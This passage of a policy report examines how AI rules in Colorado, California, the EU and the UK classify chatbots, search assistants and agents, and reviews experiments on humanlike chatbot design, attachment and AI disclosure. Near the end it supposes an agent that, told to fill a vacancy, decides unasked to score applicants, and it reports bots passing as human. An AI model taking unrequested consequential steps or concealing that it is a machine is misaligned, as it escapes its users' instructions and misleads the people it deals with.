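| Screening score | Notice, explanation, chance of human review | Nothing |
| Screening assistant | Notice, explanation, chance of human review | Probably nothing |
| General chatbot, against its terms | Unclear | Notice that the chatbot is AI, and the act's other user protections |

### Does the landlord's intention count?

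Sam's rights in the third case depend on whether the landlord is "a person" who intended the chatbot for use in a consequential decision. If so, the exclusion does not apply, and the landlord owes Sam everything a landlord who used a score would owe. If the phrase refers only to those who make and sell the chatbot, the chatbot is not automated decision-making technology, and SB 26-189 gives Sam no rights.

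The act's wording gives some support to counting the landlord's intention. Elsewhere, the act limits a developer's liability to uses that were intended or marketed "by the developer," so the legislature could specify developers when it meant only them. The act also preserves liability for deployers who use the technology in ways its developer did not intend. It would be odd if a landlord could avoid the notice duty by using a chatbot in a way its terms of use prohibit.

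On the other hand, suppliers do most of the contracting, advertising, marketing and configuring, which suggests that "intended" refers to suppliers too. The exclusion also requires a policy against using the chatbot's content in consequential decisions, and that policy would add little if a single user's forbidden purpose could defeat the exclusion. The provision on deployers' liability doesn't settle the question, because it concerns automated decision-making technology and the dispute is over whether the chatbot is such technology.

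The better reading seems to be that the landlord's intention counts, because SB 26-189 generally bases a business's duties on how it uses an output. But the August draft's rules on automated decisions do not address the exclusion. The attorney general has the power to clarify the act and could settle whether a user's intention counts by adding one sentence to the final rules.

This gap is mostly new. The 2024 act's chatbot exclusion did not apply if the technology was a substantial factor in a consequential decision, so how the landlord actually used the chatbot would probably have mattered more than its terms.

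Even if the law covers the landlord, it does not cover the chatbot's developer, which must provide documentation only for uses it marketed, configured or contracted for. The landlord would therefore have to explain the rejection without the documentation that a screening company must provide. A landlord who could not explain it would violate the draft rules. For small landlords, this might amount to a ban on asking general chatbots to choose tenants.

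The ban would be hard to enforce. Sam cannot ask for a review without knowing that the landlord consulted a chatbot, and the landlord is the one who is supposed to disclose that. Discrimination law applies in all three cases, so the landlord could still be liable if the chatbot ranked Sam lower because of race, but Sam would have to suspect discrimination before bringing a claim.

### California and the GDPR

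Two other sets of rules on automated decisions also apply regardless of the interface, but they depend more on the system's autonomy than Colorado's law does. California's privacy regulations, whose duties on automated decisions start to apply on January 1, 2027, cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in significant decisions, including those about housing. A business avoids these duties if a person knows how to interpret the output, considers it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. A landlord who carefully weighs Sam's score against his references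 would probably owe Sam an explanation in Colorado but fall outside California's rules. In Europe, however, the score itself can be the automated decision. The EU's Court of Justice held in its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023 that a credit agency makes such a decision when it calculates a score on which a lender "draws strongly" in deciding whether to grant a loan. A European landlord who nearly always followed the score could therefore bring the scoring company under Article 22, whether the score arrived as a number or in a chat.

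## Search engines and chat assistants that answer the same query

Colorado's legislature wrote its two laws with chatbots in mind, but some rules on search engines date from when search engines returned a page of links. The EU adopted its Digital Services Act in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Regulators have since had to decide whether a chat assistant that searches the web belongs in a category written for an older interface.

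Suppose someone wants to know which museums in Leeds open on Mondays. Google's results page lists museum websites, and the person opens a few of them. An AI Overview, the AI-written summary that Google sometimes puts above those links, names the museums in a short paragraph. A chat assistant can search the web and reply with a similar paragraph and some links. All three tools do the same job with the same low stakes, though only the assistant can also do other kinds of task, such as writing a poem about the museums. The EU AI Act's disclosure duty already treats the results page and the assistant differently, because the Commission's guidelines exclude plain search.

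### ChatGPT as a search engine in the EU

The Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates online intermediaries, including platforms and search engines. Its heaviest duties fall on services with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. The European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" on August 31, 2026 (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). OpenAI has until January 2027 to assess and reduce ChatGPT's systemic risks, including the spread of illegal content and harm to minors, mental well-being and elections. ChatGPT is the first generative AI service to come under these rules, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as 'very large online search engine' in the EU*.

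ChatGPT was far above the threshold. Digital Watch's *EU considers classifying ChatGPT as a search engine under the DSA* reports that its search feature had 120.4 million monthly EU users over a six-month period, and OpenAI later declared 159.1 million. PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* notes that the later figure is well below Google Search's but above Bing's.

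These figures count people who use ChatGPT to search, which is only part of what people do with it, as Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*. The Commission's announcement names ChatGPT as a whole, but Vermeulen and Lemoine describe the new duties as applying to its search function. This difference could determine whether other chatbots are designated. If a chatbot had 100 million monthly users in the EU and only 30 million of them used its web search, it would be well over the threshold if all users counted, but under it if only search users did.

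The legal argument depends on Article 3(j) of the DSA, which defines a search engine as an intermediary service that lets users search "in principle, all websites" for any subject. The query can be a keyword, a phrase, a spoken request or some other input, and the results can come in any format, so a list of links isn't required. In 2023, when ChatGPT was about to get web access, Vermeulen and Lemoine used this definition to argue that it could qualify as a search engine. OpenAI has since built search fully into ChatGPT, and people can make it their browser's default search engine.

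ChatGPT is difficult to classify because it does not search websites when it drafts a letter or answers from its training. Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026) reports that the Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies for these rules because it can respond to prompts and queries, including by searching the web. Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen said all three services warranted added scrutiny because of their large impact on citizens and society.

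*Between Search and Platform* (2026) also considers ChatGPT a hybrid, but of a search engine and a platform, because it has platform-like features such as custom applications and persistent conversations. A Commission source cited in Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a Very Large Online Platform* said that ChatGPT resembles a search engine because it can send people to websites. The source added that the conclusion would have been different if ChatGPT had been part of a social network, as Grok is part of X. Two assistants that hold identical conversations could therefore fall into different categories if only one is part of a social network.

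ChatGPT counts as a search engine despite its chat format because it has a search function and the definition covers answers in any format. The Commission's reading is convincing for the question about museums. It is less clear what a search engine's duties require when someone talks to ChatGPT about loneliness for an hour and it never searches. Vermeulen and Lemoine expect many such questions to remain open until the Commission begins supervising the service.

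Counting as a search engine can also help a company. In July 2026 the Commission used a separate law, the Digital Markets Act, to order Google to share search data with rivals. Search Engine Journal reports that a chatbot with web search can also be eligible for this data if it meets that Act's own definition of a search engine.

### AI Mode and Gemini in the UK

When the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) gave Google "strategic market status" in general search on October 10, 2025, it had to decide which of Google's products the status covered. The status allows the CMA to impose rules on Google's conduct in general search for five years. The CMA's decision, *Strategic market status investigation into Google's general search services* (2025), defines general search as a service that searches the web, and can draw on other sources, to return information on any subject. The definition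 does not mention an interface, and the CMA accepts that people can reach Google's search through voice assistants and smart speakers as well as web pages.

The designation covers AI Overviews and AI Mode, the part of Google Search where people can ask a question and follow up in conversation. The CMA reasoned that both are integral to the product people get when they search. Google agreed, and nobody who responded to the consultations argued for leaving them out. But the CMA left out Gemini, Google's separate chat assistant.

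AI Mode and Gemini are closely matched Google products, but their legal treatment differs. Both have a conversational interface, and either might consult Google Search to answer the question about museums. The designation covers the whole answer in AI Mode, but in Gemini it covers only the results that Google Search supplies, not the reply that Gemini writes from them.

The CMA looked at how Google offers Gemini and how people use it. On the first point, Gemini consults Google Search for only a minority of prompts. When it does, it sends a query, receives ranked results, and combines them with other material in an original reply. The CMA therefore treated Gemini as a "user" of Google Search. It also accepted that Gemini could be a way into Google Search, since one of Gemini's tables linked to the results page. But the Chrome browser is also a way into Google Search, and the designation excludes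 both.

The evidence on the second point was mixed. A survey for the CMA asked about looking for products, simple information and particular websites. For each task, between 5% and 9% of all consumers used AI assistants frequently or most often. In separate interviews, assistant users said they still used search engines, sometimes to check what the assistant had told them. Gemini received less than 1% as many queries as Google Search.

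The point about original replies is the weaker of the two, because AI Overviews are also newly generated text. The usage figures are a better reason to treat the products differently, but they can change quickly. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *KGI Comments on SMS Investigation into Google's General Search Services* (2025) raised concerns about treating Gemini as a regular user of Google Search. The institute also warned that Google could easily change several of the factors that kept Gemini out if it saw an advantage. Google decides, for example, whether Gemini has a separate app and brand.

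The CMA replied that no single factor was decisive and that Google must keep checking which of its products fit the definition. It promised to consult the public before deciding whether to add Gemini, and it could include only Gemini's search uses. Growth in those uses or closer technical links with Google Search might prompt a review. Google wanted a much higher threshold, such as requiring Gemini to share its branding, access and revenue model with Google Search and to lead the market for AI assistants, but the CMA refused to limit itself in this way.

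Some CMA rules still apply to Gemini despite its exclusion. In June 2026 the CMA required Google to give publishers control over how its generative AI uses the content it collects for search. PPC Land's *UK regulator forces Google to give publishers AI opt-out rights today* explains that the rule covers AI features inside search and "broader" services such as Gemini. The CMA's *Google search publisher conduct requirement* (2026) also requires Google to give publishers detailed figures on how people engage with their content in its search features. A newspaper can therefore expect such figures for AI Mode but not for Gemini.

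### Can a chat assistant be someone's default search engine?

The CMA has also proposed that Google show Android and Chrome users a choice screen, where they pick their default search service from a list. In September 2026 it revised the plan to let AI assistants appear on the list if they meet criteria on search, technical performance and security. Its chief executive, Sarah Cardell, explained in a press release (CMA, 2026) that people increasingly use assistants "as their search service."

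Critics thought it inconsistent that ChatGPT could now count as a search service for the choice screen while Gemini stayed outside general search. Rijo (2026), in *Google faces 12-slot UK search choice screen open to AI assistants*, reports that four respondents, most of them publishers or their trade groups, had used Gemini's exclusion to argue against admitting any AI service. Google makes a similar argument in EconoTimes' *Google Challenges UK Plan to Include AI Assistants on Search Choice Screens* (2026). But the CMA had said in 2025 that its finding on Gemini implied nothing about other companies' assistants. The two decisions also have different purposes, since the designation identifies where Google has entrenched power and the choice screen is supposed to show people alternatives.

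One anonymous response, *Submission to the Competition and Markets Authority*, asks for separate choice screens because chatbots do not give users the "ten blue links" they expect from search. This argument has become harder to sustain now that Google's own results can begin with an AI-written answer. OpenAI made much the same point to the CMA, according to Rijo.

DuckDuckGo, a smaller search engine, has a stronger objection, to how the CMA would measure popularity. If more than 12 services qualify, the CMA expects to give five places to the most popular and seven to others at random. For the first six months, it would measure popularity by app downloads. DuckDuckGo says this would favor assistants over search engines, because people download chat apps for many reasons besides search. The CMA expects to decide by the end of 2026 whether to impose the requirement.

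### Chatbots that the Online Safety Act missed

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 requires certain services to protect users from illegal content and children from harmful content. Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces it. The Act does not mention AI, so it covers a chatbot only if the chatbot fits one of its categories. RPC's *Ofcom publishes an explainer on the regulation of AI chatbots* lists three of them: services where users share content with each other, search services, and services with pornographic content. According to Mondaq's *Chatbots and the UK's Online Safety Act*, the Act defines a search engine as a service or function that enables people to search more than one website or database.

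An assistant that checks several museum websites fits that definition, whether it answers with links or in conversation. A companion chatbot that talks privately with one person may fit none of the categories. Adding one feature can bring it into a category, even if its personality and conversations stay the same.

| Version of a companion chatbot | Covered by the Act? |
|---|---|
| Talks to one user at a time and has none of the features below | No |
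| Searches several websites for its answers | Yes, as a search service |
| Lets users share chats or characters with each other | Yes, as a user-to-user service |
| Can generate pornographic content | Yes, and it needs highly effective age checks |

Coverage can even vary within one product. In a statement about Grok that RPC quotes, Ofcom said that images and videos a chatbot creates without searching the internet are "not generally in scope." But if a user posts such an image on a social network, the Act treats it as user-generated content, like anything else people share there.

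A private chatbot can fall outside the Act because it produces its own material, not because it converses. The legislature wrote the Act for harmful material that comes from other users or from websites. An image generator with a text box and a button but no chat would be outside for the same reason if it had no search function, did not let users share content and did not produce pornography.

The gap excludes some of the services where the stakes are highest. Ofcom's *Open letter to UK online service providers regarding Generative AI and chatbots* (2024) followed incidents that included the death of an American teenager who had formed a relationship with a chatbot based on a *Game of Thrones* character. Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) found that children use chatbots more than adults do, and that both groups use them for companionship. The Act as written protects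 a 14-year-old who asks about extreme diets if a chatbot searches several websites for the answer, but may not if a companion chatbot generates the advice itself.

Some critics see the Act's failure to mention AI as a sign that it was already out of date, according to the law firm Wiggin. Ofcom has answered that the Act covers much AI content anyway, since it applies to what users share, whether a person or a machine made it. That is a good answer for social networks but not for private conversations. Ofcom accepts that it can act only on harms the Act covers, and that extending its powers is up to the government and Parliament.

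On December 8, 2026, the government opened a seven-week consultation on closing the gap. DCMS's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026) describes proposals to make more chatbots protect children and families from illegal content. Advice on extreme dieting is often legal, so a duty limited to illegal content might not stop a companion chatbot from giving it. If Parliament extends the Act to "chatbots," its coverage will depend partly on the interface and could exclude an image generator operated by a button. A rule for services that generate content would cover both chatbots and image generators.

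## Experiments on whether humanlike design changes what people do

New York bans chatbots that feign emotions with children, and the EU and many US states require AI notices. Lawmakers expect people to trust a machine more, or grow attached to it, when it resembles a person, and expect reminders that it is a machine to help. Experiments can test these expectations separately by giving people systems that do the same job but look, sound or write differently.

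### The android fallacy and the reply to it

Richards, a law professor, and Smart, a roboticist, argue in *How Should the Law Think About Robots?* (2016) that the law should ignore robots' resemblance to people. They describe an "android fallacy," the idea that robots are "just like people" and that the difference between humanoid and other robots is meaningful. Lawyers often understand new technology through metaphors, and a bad metaphor can lead to bad rules. Even engineers call cameras "eyes" and describe robots as "scared" of obstacles. Richards and Smart consider this habit dangerous in drafting legislation because, in their view, robots are tools and will remain so for many years.

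Greater autonomy makes it more tempting to treat a robot, mistakenly, as responsible for its own actions, because its behavior is harder to trace to somebody's commands. Air Canada's defense in *Moffatt*, as the tribunal understood it, treated a chatbot this way. *I, Robot?* (2024), a handbook chapter on whether robots could be legal persons, argues that fiction has distorted much of that debate. If legal rules depend only on what a robot does, two hospital robots that deliver the wrong drug equally often should be treated the same, even if only one has a face.

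Ryan Calo, Kate Darling and Woodrow Hartzog, who also write about robots and the law, reply that people respond to a robot's resemblance to a person, often while knowing that it is a machine. They argue that designers can exploit this response, without claiming that robots are people. Soldiers have sometimes put themselves in danger to save a military robot, and a company could use the same tendency to get customers to reveal more about themselves or spend more.

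Both sides can therefore agree that a chatbot has no feelings and still disagree about a law on simulated feelings. Their disagreement is partly over the factual question of how much a humanlike manner changes people's behavior when the machine's function stays the same.

### Do people rely more on a humanlike system?

In the best-known early experiment, *The Mind in the Machine* (2014), Waytz, Heafner and Epley put 100 people in a driving simulator. One group drove an ordinary car, and a second had a car that could control its own steering and speed. A third had the same automated car, but it was called Iris, was described as female and spoke in a recorded human voice. The recordings closely followed the script an experimenter read aloud to the second group, so those two groups got much the same information.

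The researchers then staged a practically unavoidable crash, in which another car pulled out and hit the participant's car. Only one person, who was driving the ordinary car, avoided it. The researchers measured trust through questionnaires, changes in heart rate, and how startled the drivers looked. Overall trust in Iris was 0.48 standard deviations (Cohen's *d*) higher than in the unnamed automated car. If trust follows a bell curve, the average driver in the Iris group trusted the car more than about 68% of those in the other group did. The difference was larger for physical reactions (*d* = 0.68) but not statistically significant for self-reported trust. Drivers also blamed Iris less for the crash.

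The experiment is good evidence that presentation can affect how people feel about a machine. It is weaker evidence of danger, because the crash in which drivers stayed calm was unavoidable. Drivers in both automated groups looked away from the road less than 3% of the time, so the experiment could not show whether a friendly voice weakens the supervision that a Level 2 car needs. It also introduced Iris's name, gender and voice together, so nobody can tell which of them mattered.

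More recent experiments concern text. Anderl, Klein and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT*, found that people judged information more credible in a conversation than as static text. They also had more trouble spotting inaccuracies in the conversational version. Other experiments have found similar credibility ratings across interfaces, so the effect of conversation alone remains uncertain.

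It is hard to hold everything else constant in such comparisons. *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026) describes an experiment in which a friendly chatbot named Drew made a false statement. People then got a correction from a web page, from Drew or from a separate expert chatbot. The chatbots asked for the user's reasoning, challenged it with evidence and invited the user to reflect, which a static page can't do. Any advantage of chat in this design could therefore come from the exchange and not from Drew's name or manner. Matched pairs outside the laboratory have the same problem.

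Varying a chatbot's manner avoids this difficulty. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions with a chatbot's answer already on the screen. For each person, three of the answers, chosen at random, were right and three were wrong. Some participants got a warm chatbot and the others a neutral one. Everyone could open other websites, and a browser extension recorded which ones they visited.

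When the chatbot was wrong, a warm manner roughly doubled the odds that people would choose its answer (a log-odds coefficient of 0.72, *p* = 0.03). Someone with a 50% chance of accepting the neutral chatbot's mistake would have about a 67% chance of accepting the warm one's. This is the clearest support for the idea that a humanlike manner increases reliance when accuracy stays the same.

But the warm chatbot's users did not give significantly fewer correct answers. Perhaps some people whom the warm chatbot misled would otherwise have chosen a different wrong answer, since each multiple-choice question had several. A modest loss of accuracy could also easily go undetected in a sample of 199 people. And the neutral chatbot wasn't very cold. Participants rated its warmth at 4.78 on a seven-point scale, against 5.66 for the warm one.

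Warmth also seemed to increase agreement with correct answers, though this result narrowly missed significance. If warmth increases agreement with both correct and incorrect answers, it helps users of a reliable chatbot but hurts users of an unreliable one, so a regulator would have more reason to worry about warmth in a chatbot that is often wrong.

Users' own beliefs mattered at least as much as the chatbot's style. People who generally trusted chatbots were more likely to accept wrong answers, while those who thought a question was hard for the chatbot were much less likely to. Some participants checked everything and others checked nothing. Yazan and colleagues also found that people who consulted another AI source were more often right, whereas visiting ordinary websites made no significant difference. Participants chose how to check, so this pattern may reflect differences between the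 people who chose each method.

The strongest contrary evidence comes from a larger experiment. Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, gave 2,400 people in six countries different versions of one chatbot. The most humanlike version had a human name and emoji, informal language, varying response times, and a warm and sociable manner. The least humanlike had a robot emoji and kept to the facts. After chatting for about four minutes on everyday topics such as food, each participant decided how many of 100 points to entrust to the chatbot in a game with real rewards.

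Users found the humanlike version more human and sent it more messages (*d* = 0.25), but they did not entrust it with more points (*d* = 0.002). Further tests ruled out even a fairly small effect of 0.2 on points in either direction. Users also rated the two versions as equally competent, which may explain why they did not trust the humanlike one more.

All the researchers did this work at Google, which sells chatbots, but the null result is precise enough to take seriously. It doesn't contradict the results on wrong answers, because entrusting points to a chatbot after talking about food is different from accepting its answer to a factual question. The averages may also hide differences between countries. Humanlike design seemed to increase Brazilian participants' self-reported trust, while one humanlike version reduced it in Japan. Those results are tentative because only about 100 people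 in each country used each version.

Lawmakers who want to regulate humanlike design also need to know which features make a system seem human. *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026) reports an experiment with about 1,250 people and eight versions of an AI decision-support system. The versions varied in whether the name, picture and wording were humanlike or machine-like. Together, these features explained only 1.6% of the variation in how human the system seemed. Wording mattered most, and one version with humanlike wording seemed more human than another with a human name and photograph but machine-like wording (*d* = 0.41).

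When Schimmelpfennig and colleagues asked 1,100 people in ten countries what had made a chatbot seem human or not, 32% mentioned the flow of the conversation, 24% how well it understood their point of view, and 23% its response speed. Fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness. A shop that renames its bot from Emma to OrderBot without changing how it converses may therefore do little to change how human it seems to customers.

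### Attachment and well-being

Experiments that last a few minutes can't show whether people become attached to a chatbot. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, ran a four-week experiment for *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, in which 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT. The researchers randomly assigned participants to text or to one of two voice modes, one with a more engaging manner, and also assigned the kind of conversation. They measured loneliness, socializing with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use.

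Neither the use of voice or text nor the topic of conversation significantly affected these outcomes. People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse, but this doesn't show that heavy use harmed them, since lonely people may talk to chatbots more.

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), an earlier analysis of the trial, reported that people who used voice were less lonely and less dependent than people who used text, after adjusting for how long they used the chatbot. That adjustment is a problem because the researchers randomly assigned people to voice or text, but did not assign how much they used it. If voice led some people to use the chatbot more and others to use it less, comparing people with equal usage would compare different kinds of people. The result without a significant effect is therefore safer to rely on, although a trial of 981 people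 is too small to rule out small effects. Neither analysis suggests that voice is worse than text.

A British trial changed what the chatbot said instead of how it delivered its words. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) used a steering vector, a set of numbers added to a language model's internal calculations to change its behavior, to make the model joke, simulate emotion, claim personal experiences, and show an interest in the user. Adding more of the vector made the model seek a relationship more strongly, while subtracting it made the model cold and formal. Users could not easily override the vector by asking the model to behave differently.

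The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to models with one of five strengths of relationship-seeking behavior. Participants talked to their model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The table compares participants who had relationship-seeking models with those who had relationship-avoiding models. Most outcomes are on 100-point scales, but the two health measures are in standard deviations (SD).

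| Outcome | Effect of a relationship-seeking model |
|---|---|
| Feeling that the AI understood them | +10.3 points |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 points |
| Wish for AI companionship in future | +5.8 points |
| Reliance on the AI | +2.7 points |
| How helpful the AI was | +0.2 points, not significant |
| Emotional health | 0.00 SD, not significant |
| Social health | +0.04 SD, not significant |

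Relationship-seeking behavior therefore increased attachment but didn't make the model more useful or its users healthier. In the first conversation, people found the relationship-seeking models 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Over the same period, sadness at the end of conversations grew.

These results don't show that humanlike behavior damages the average adult's mental health within a month. The margin of error for emotional health was only about 0.05 standard deviations, so any average effect was probably tiny. But a minority could still be harmed even if the average effect is tiny. Kirk and colleagues looked for people who came to want the conversations more while enjoying them less, a pattern they regard as a sign of dependency. They estimate that one more person shows this pattern for every 23 who use a relationship-seeking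 model instead of a cold one. Among people who also discuss emotional topics, it is one more for every 11. The pattern is only a warning sign, and the trial did not follow people long enough to find out what happened to them later.

Attachment peaked with moderately relationship-seeking models and fell at the highest setting, perhaps because the models' claims of lived experience put people off. The researchers estimated that a typical model released in 2025 was slightly less relationship-seeking than those at the peak. A company that toned down its most extreme companion could therefore make users more attached to it.

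Discussing emotional and personal matters instead of politics also increased people's reliance by 8.6 points, about three times the effect of the relationship-seeking manner. These were everyday conversations, not treatment like Therabot's. Giving the model a memory of past conversations had little effect, although it made people slightly more likely to see the AI as a friend. This finding fits poorly with laws such as New York's Article 47, which treat memory as one of the marks of a companion.

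### Does it help to tell people?

Disclosing that a caller is a machine can greatly change people's behavior when they would otherwise think they were talking to a human. In a field experiment reported in *Machines vs. Humans* (2019), Luo, Tong and colleagues randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to get sales calls from chatbots or human workers. The customers belonged to a financial services company, according to INFORMS's *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times*. Chatbots that did not disclose that they were machines sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When chatbots disclosed it before the conversation began, purchases fell by more than 79.7%.

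Customers who knew they were talking to a machine were curt and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic, though it was just as competent as when customers didn't know. Disclosing this later in the call softened the effect, which is a reason for laws to specify when a notice must appear. The effect was also weaker among customers with experience of AI. Since far more people have that experience now than in 2019, a notice today may put off fewer customers.

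Another experiment separated what people believed about their partner from what the partner did. In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (2019), Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues had 698 people play at least 50 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if both cooperate. Some played with a person and others with a bot. The researchers told about half of the participants the truth about their partner and misled the rest.

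Bots that passed as human got more cooperation than real humans did. Telling people that their partner was a bot reduced cooperation by about ten percentage points, which eliminated this advantage. The researchers then told another 190 players that their partner was a bot but that they would probably do better if they treated it like a human. This advice made essentially no difference. Players who cooperated more usually earned more, so people who cooperated less because of the disclosure may have earned less as a result.

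In both experiments, disclosure made people warier of a machine that was performing well, so it did not calibrate their trust. The customers did not learn whether the chatbot's advice was good. The players responded to how their partner had behaved, but after the same early moves they still cooperated less with a supposed bot than with a supposed human. Nobody should expect disclosure to improve people's decisions, but a law can still require it on the ground that people are entitled to know what they are dealing with, even if knowing makes them buy or cooperate less.

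Users of companion apps, by contrast, usually know from the start that their companion is an AI, but this doesn't stop them from seeing it as humanlike. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues told participants plainly that they were talking to a chatbot and barred it from claiming to be human. Still, 68% of the people in the ten-country study rated it as somewhat or completely humanlike, and 75% rated it as conscious. Kirk and colleagues found that people became attached to a model that most of them still regarded as more like a tool than a friend. Disclosure may have weakened these reactions, but neither team tested this by including a group that believed it was talking to a person.

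None of these experiments randomly assigned some users to receive repeated reminders and others to receive none. The British trial also gives reason to doubt reminders that depend on session length. Attachment grew there through conversations of five to ten minutes, so a reminder after two or three hours of continuous use would never have appeared.

### Which duties the evidence supports

A single clear notice is well justified where people might mistake a machine for a human, as in a sales call, because it corrects a false belief that affects what they do. A rule like Maine's, which depends on whether a reasonable consumer might be misled, fits this evidence better than one that requires every chatbot to give notice. Regulators applying such a rule should pay at least as much attention to how a system writes as to its name and picture.

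A disclosure notice is a poor remedy for overreliance, because most people who accept a warm chatbot's wrong answer already know it is a chatbot. The evidence better supports testing the finished product, including its tone, as the FDA is considering for medical chatbots. A maker could run a test like the one in *The Decision to Verify*, planting wrong answers and counting how many users accept them from the warm version and from a plainer one. If the difference were large, the maker could reduce either the warmth or the errors.

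The British trial gives some support for restricting behavior that seeks a relationship, such as claims to have feelings, because it shows that this behavior causes attachment without making the chatbot more helpful. But the steering vector changed several behaviors together, so the trial can't show which items on New York's list of banned features matter. Its participants were also adults, so the state has to assume that children are affected at least as strongly. This has not been shown, but assuming it is a reasonable precaution given the deaths that prompted these laws, and a trial that deliberately exposed children to such a chatbot would be hard to justify.

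The evidence gives little reason for a law to apply to a system just because it has a voice or a human name. Text and voice had similar effects in the OpenAI and MIT trial, and a human name had little effect when the system wrote like a machine. To this extent, Richards and Smart are right that resemblance to people is a bad basis for classifying machines. But when a chatbot tells a user it will miss them, that is conduct as well as resemblance, and a law can address it without treating the chatbot as a person.

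Timed reminders have the weakest support. They might still help people notice how long they have been talking, which is a different aim from correcting beliefs about what the chatbot is. States could test this by having operators randomly vary the interval between reminders for adult users and report whether users who get more reminders end their sessions sooner or feel less dependent a month later.

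## How current rules classify AI agents

In most of the experiments on humanlike design, people talked to a machine. An AI agent, which plans and carries out multi-step tasks with tools such as a browser or a phone line, may finish a job without talking to anyone except the person who assigned it. In that case, rules written for chatbots may not apply, even when a mistake would have serious consequences.

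Suppose a company builds three agents on the same language model. The first phones restaurants to book tables. The second fills in web forms, such as applications for parking permits. The third reads job applications and gives a recruiter a ranked list. Unlike the two hiring tools, these agents differ in function and stakes. But they share a model, so any difference in their legal treatment must come from what they do, whom they deal with or how the company sells them.

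### The EU's disclosure duty for agents

Article 50(1) of the AI Act requires a notice when an AI system interacts directly with people. In its July 2026 guidelines, the European Commission applies this to any agent that can interact with the person instructing it or with other people while it carries out a task. Example tasks include making bookings, managing correspondence, negotiating contracts and buying things.

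The agent must disclose that it is artificial and for whom it is acting. The Commission's sample wording for phone calls, "This is an AI-powered assistant," does not say whom the agent represents, so a restaurant employee who heard only that would not know whom to contact about a missed reservation. The spoken notice has to come at the start of the call, and a distinctive tone alone is not enough. In an email, the agent could put an AI label at the top. The Commission also suggests verifiable credentials, such as electronic attestations in the EU's digital identity wallets, which could help prove that an agent's user has authorized it.

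William Fry's *Time Running Out as AI Transparency Guidelines Published* (2026) calls this a "decisively agentic reading" of Article 50(1). The guidelines are not binding. Their duty to name the person behind the agent is more open to challenge than the rest, because Article 50(1) only requires that people be informed they are interacting with AI.

A provider often can't know before release whether its agent will interact with people. The Commission therefore wants providers to build and instruct such agents to identify themselves wherever they are reasonably likely to encounter a person, including someone who represents a company. An agent must also identify itself to its own user at every new interaction and at key steps, such as when the user authorizes an action or receives a report.

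If the restaurant also used an AI agent to answer its phone, the two machines could in principle make the booking without a notice, because the duty does not cover exchanges that reach no person. In practice, the caller would still have to identify itself because a person might pick up. Walsh's 2015 proposal would also have required machines to identify themselves to each other.

The form-filling agent is harder to classify because the same agent might submit some forms that a person reads and others that only software processes. An employee would probably read a complaint, for example, but software might process a parking permit application without anyone reading it. Since one message and one reply can count as an interaction, a complaint that an employee will read and may answer probably needs a notice. The agent can write the notice in a comment box, but a form that asks only for a name,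 a license plate and a date has no place for one.

The agent that ranks job applicants never deals with them directly, so they get no notice from it under Article 50(1) of the EU AI Act. A restaurant employee is therefore entitled to two facts about whoever is booking a table, while job applicants are owed notice only under a separate duty in Article 26, which applies from December 2027.

The general disclosure laws in Maine and Utah protect consumers who deal with a business's AI. They probably don't help the restaurant employee, who works for a business and is dealing with a consumer's AI.

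### What is a general-purpose agent for?

High-risk status under the AI Act depends mainly on intended purpose. The third agent is therefore easy to classify if its maker sells it for ranking job applicants, a use the Act lists as high-risk. But a company could also sell one agent that does all three jobs, and its purpose would in practice be whatever the user asks for.

Under the Commission's draft guidelines, high-risk uses of a general-purpose system count as intended unless the provider consistently excludes them. An agent advertised as able to "handle any office task" could therefore be high-risk, even for a customer who only uses it to book restaurants.

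Agents make the principle harder to apply than chatbots do, because users can give them a goal instead of a task. A manager might write, "Fill this vacancy by Friday," and the agent might decide to score the applicants and invite the top five. Scoring applicants is a listed use, but neither the provider nor the manager asked for it. An agent's capabilities also depend on the tools the customer connects, such as a recruitment database that the provider has never seen.

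The rule that an employer can become the provider fits a firm that configures an agent to process every batch of applications. It is less clear whether a manager who types one sentence to an agent has set up anything. A small firm could also hardly produce a provider's technical documentation for a one-off request.

The opposite approach, letting a provider escape the rules by forbidding hiring in its terms of service, would leave applicants with little protection. Regulators could check how the agent behaves as well as read the terms and marketing. If testers asked it 100 times to rank applicants and it refused 97 times, the provider could fairly say that it had excluded the use, but with only ten refusals the exclusion would be mostly nominal. Testers would have to include indirect requests like the manager's, since an agent might refuse to "rank these candidates" and still rank them while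 filling a vacancy.

### Medical agents

In its August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA covers agents separately and describes them as systems that can autonomously plan and execute multi-step tasks or use external tools. According to Covington, the FDA says some agents may fall outside device regulation while others could be devices, depending on what they do. The agency proposes no separate framework for agents, but it acknowledges that they may bring their own risks and asks whether they need additional evaluation and oversight.

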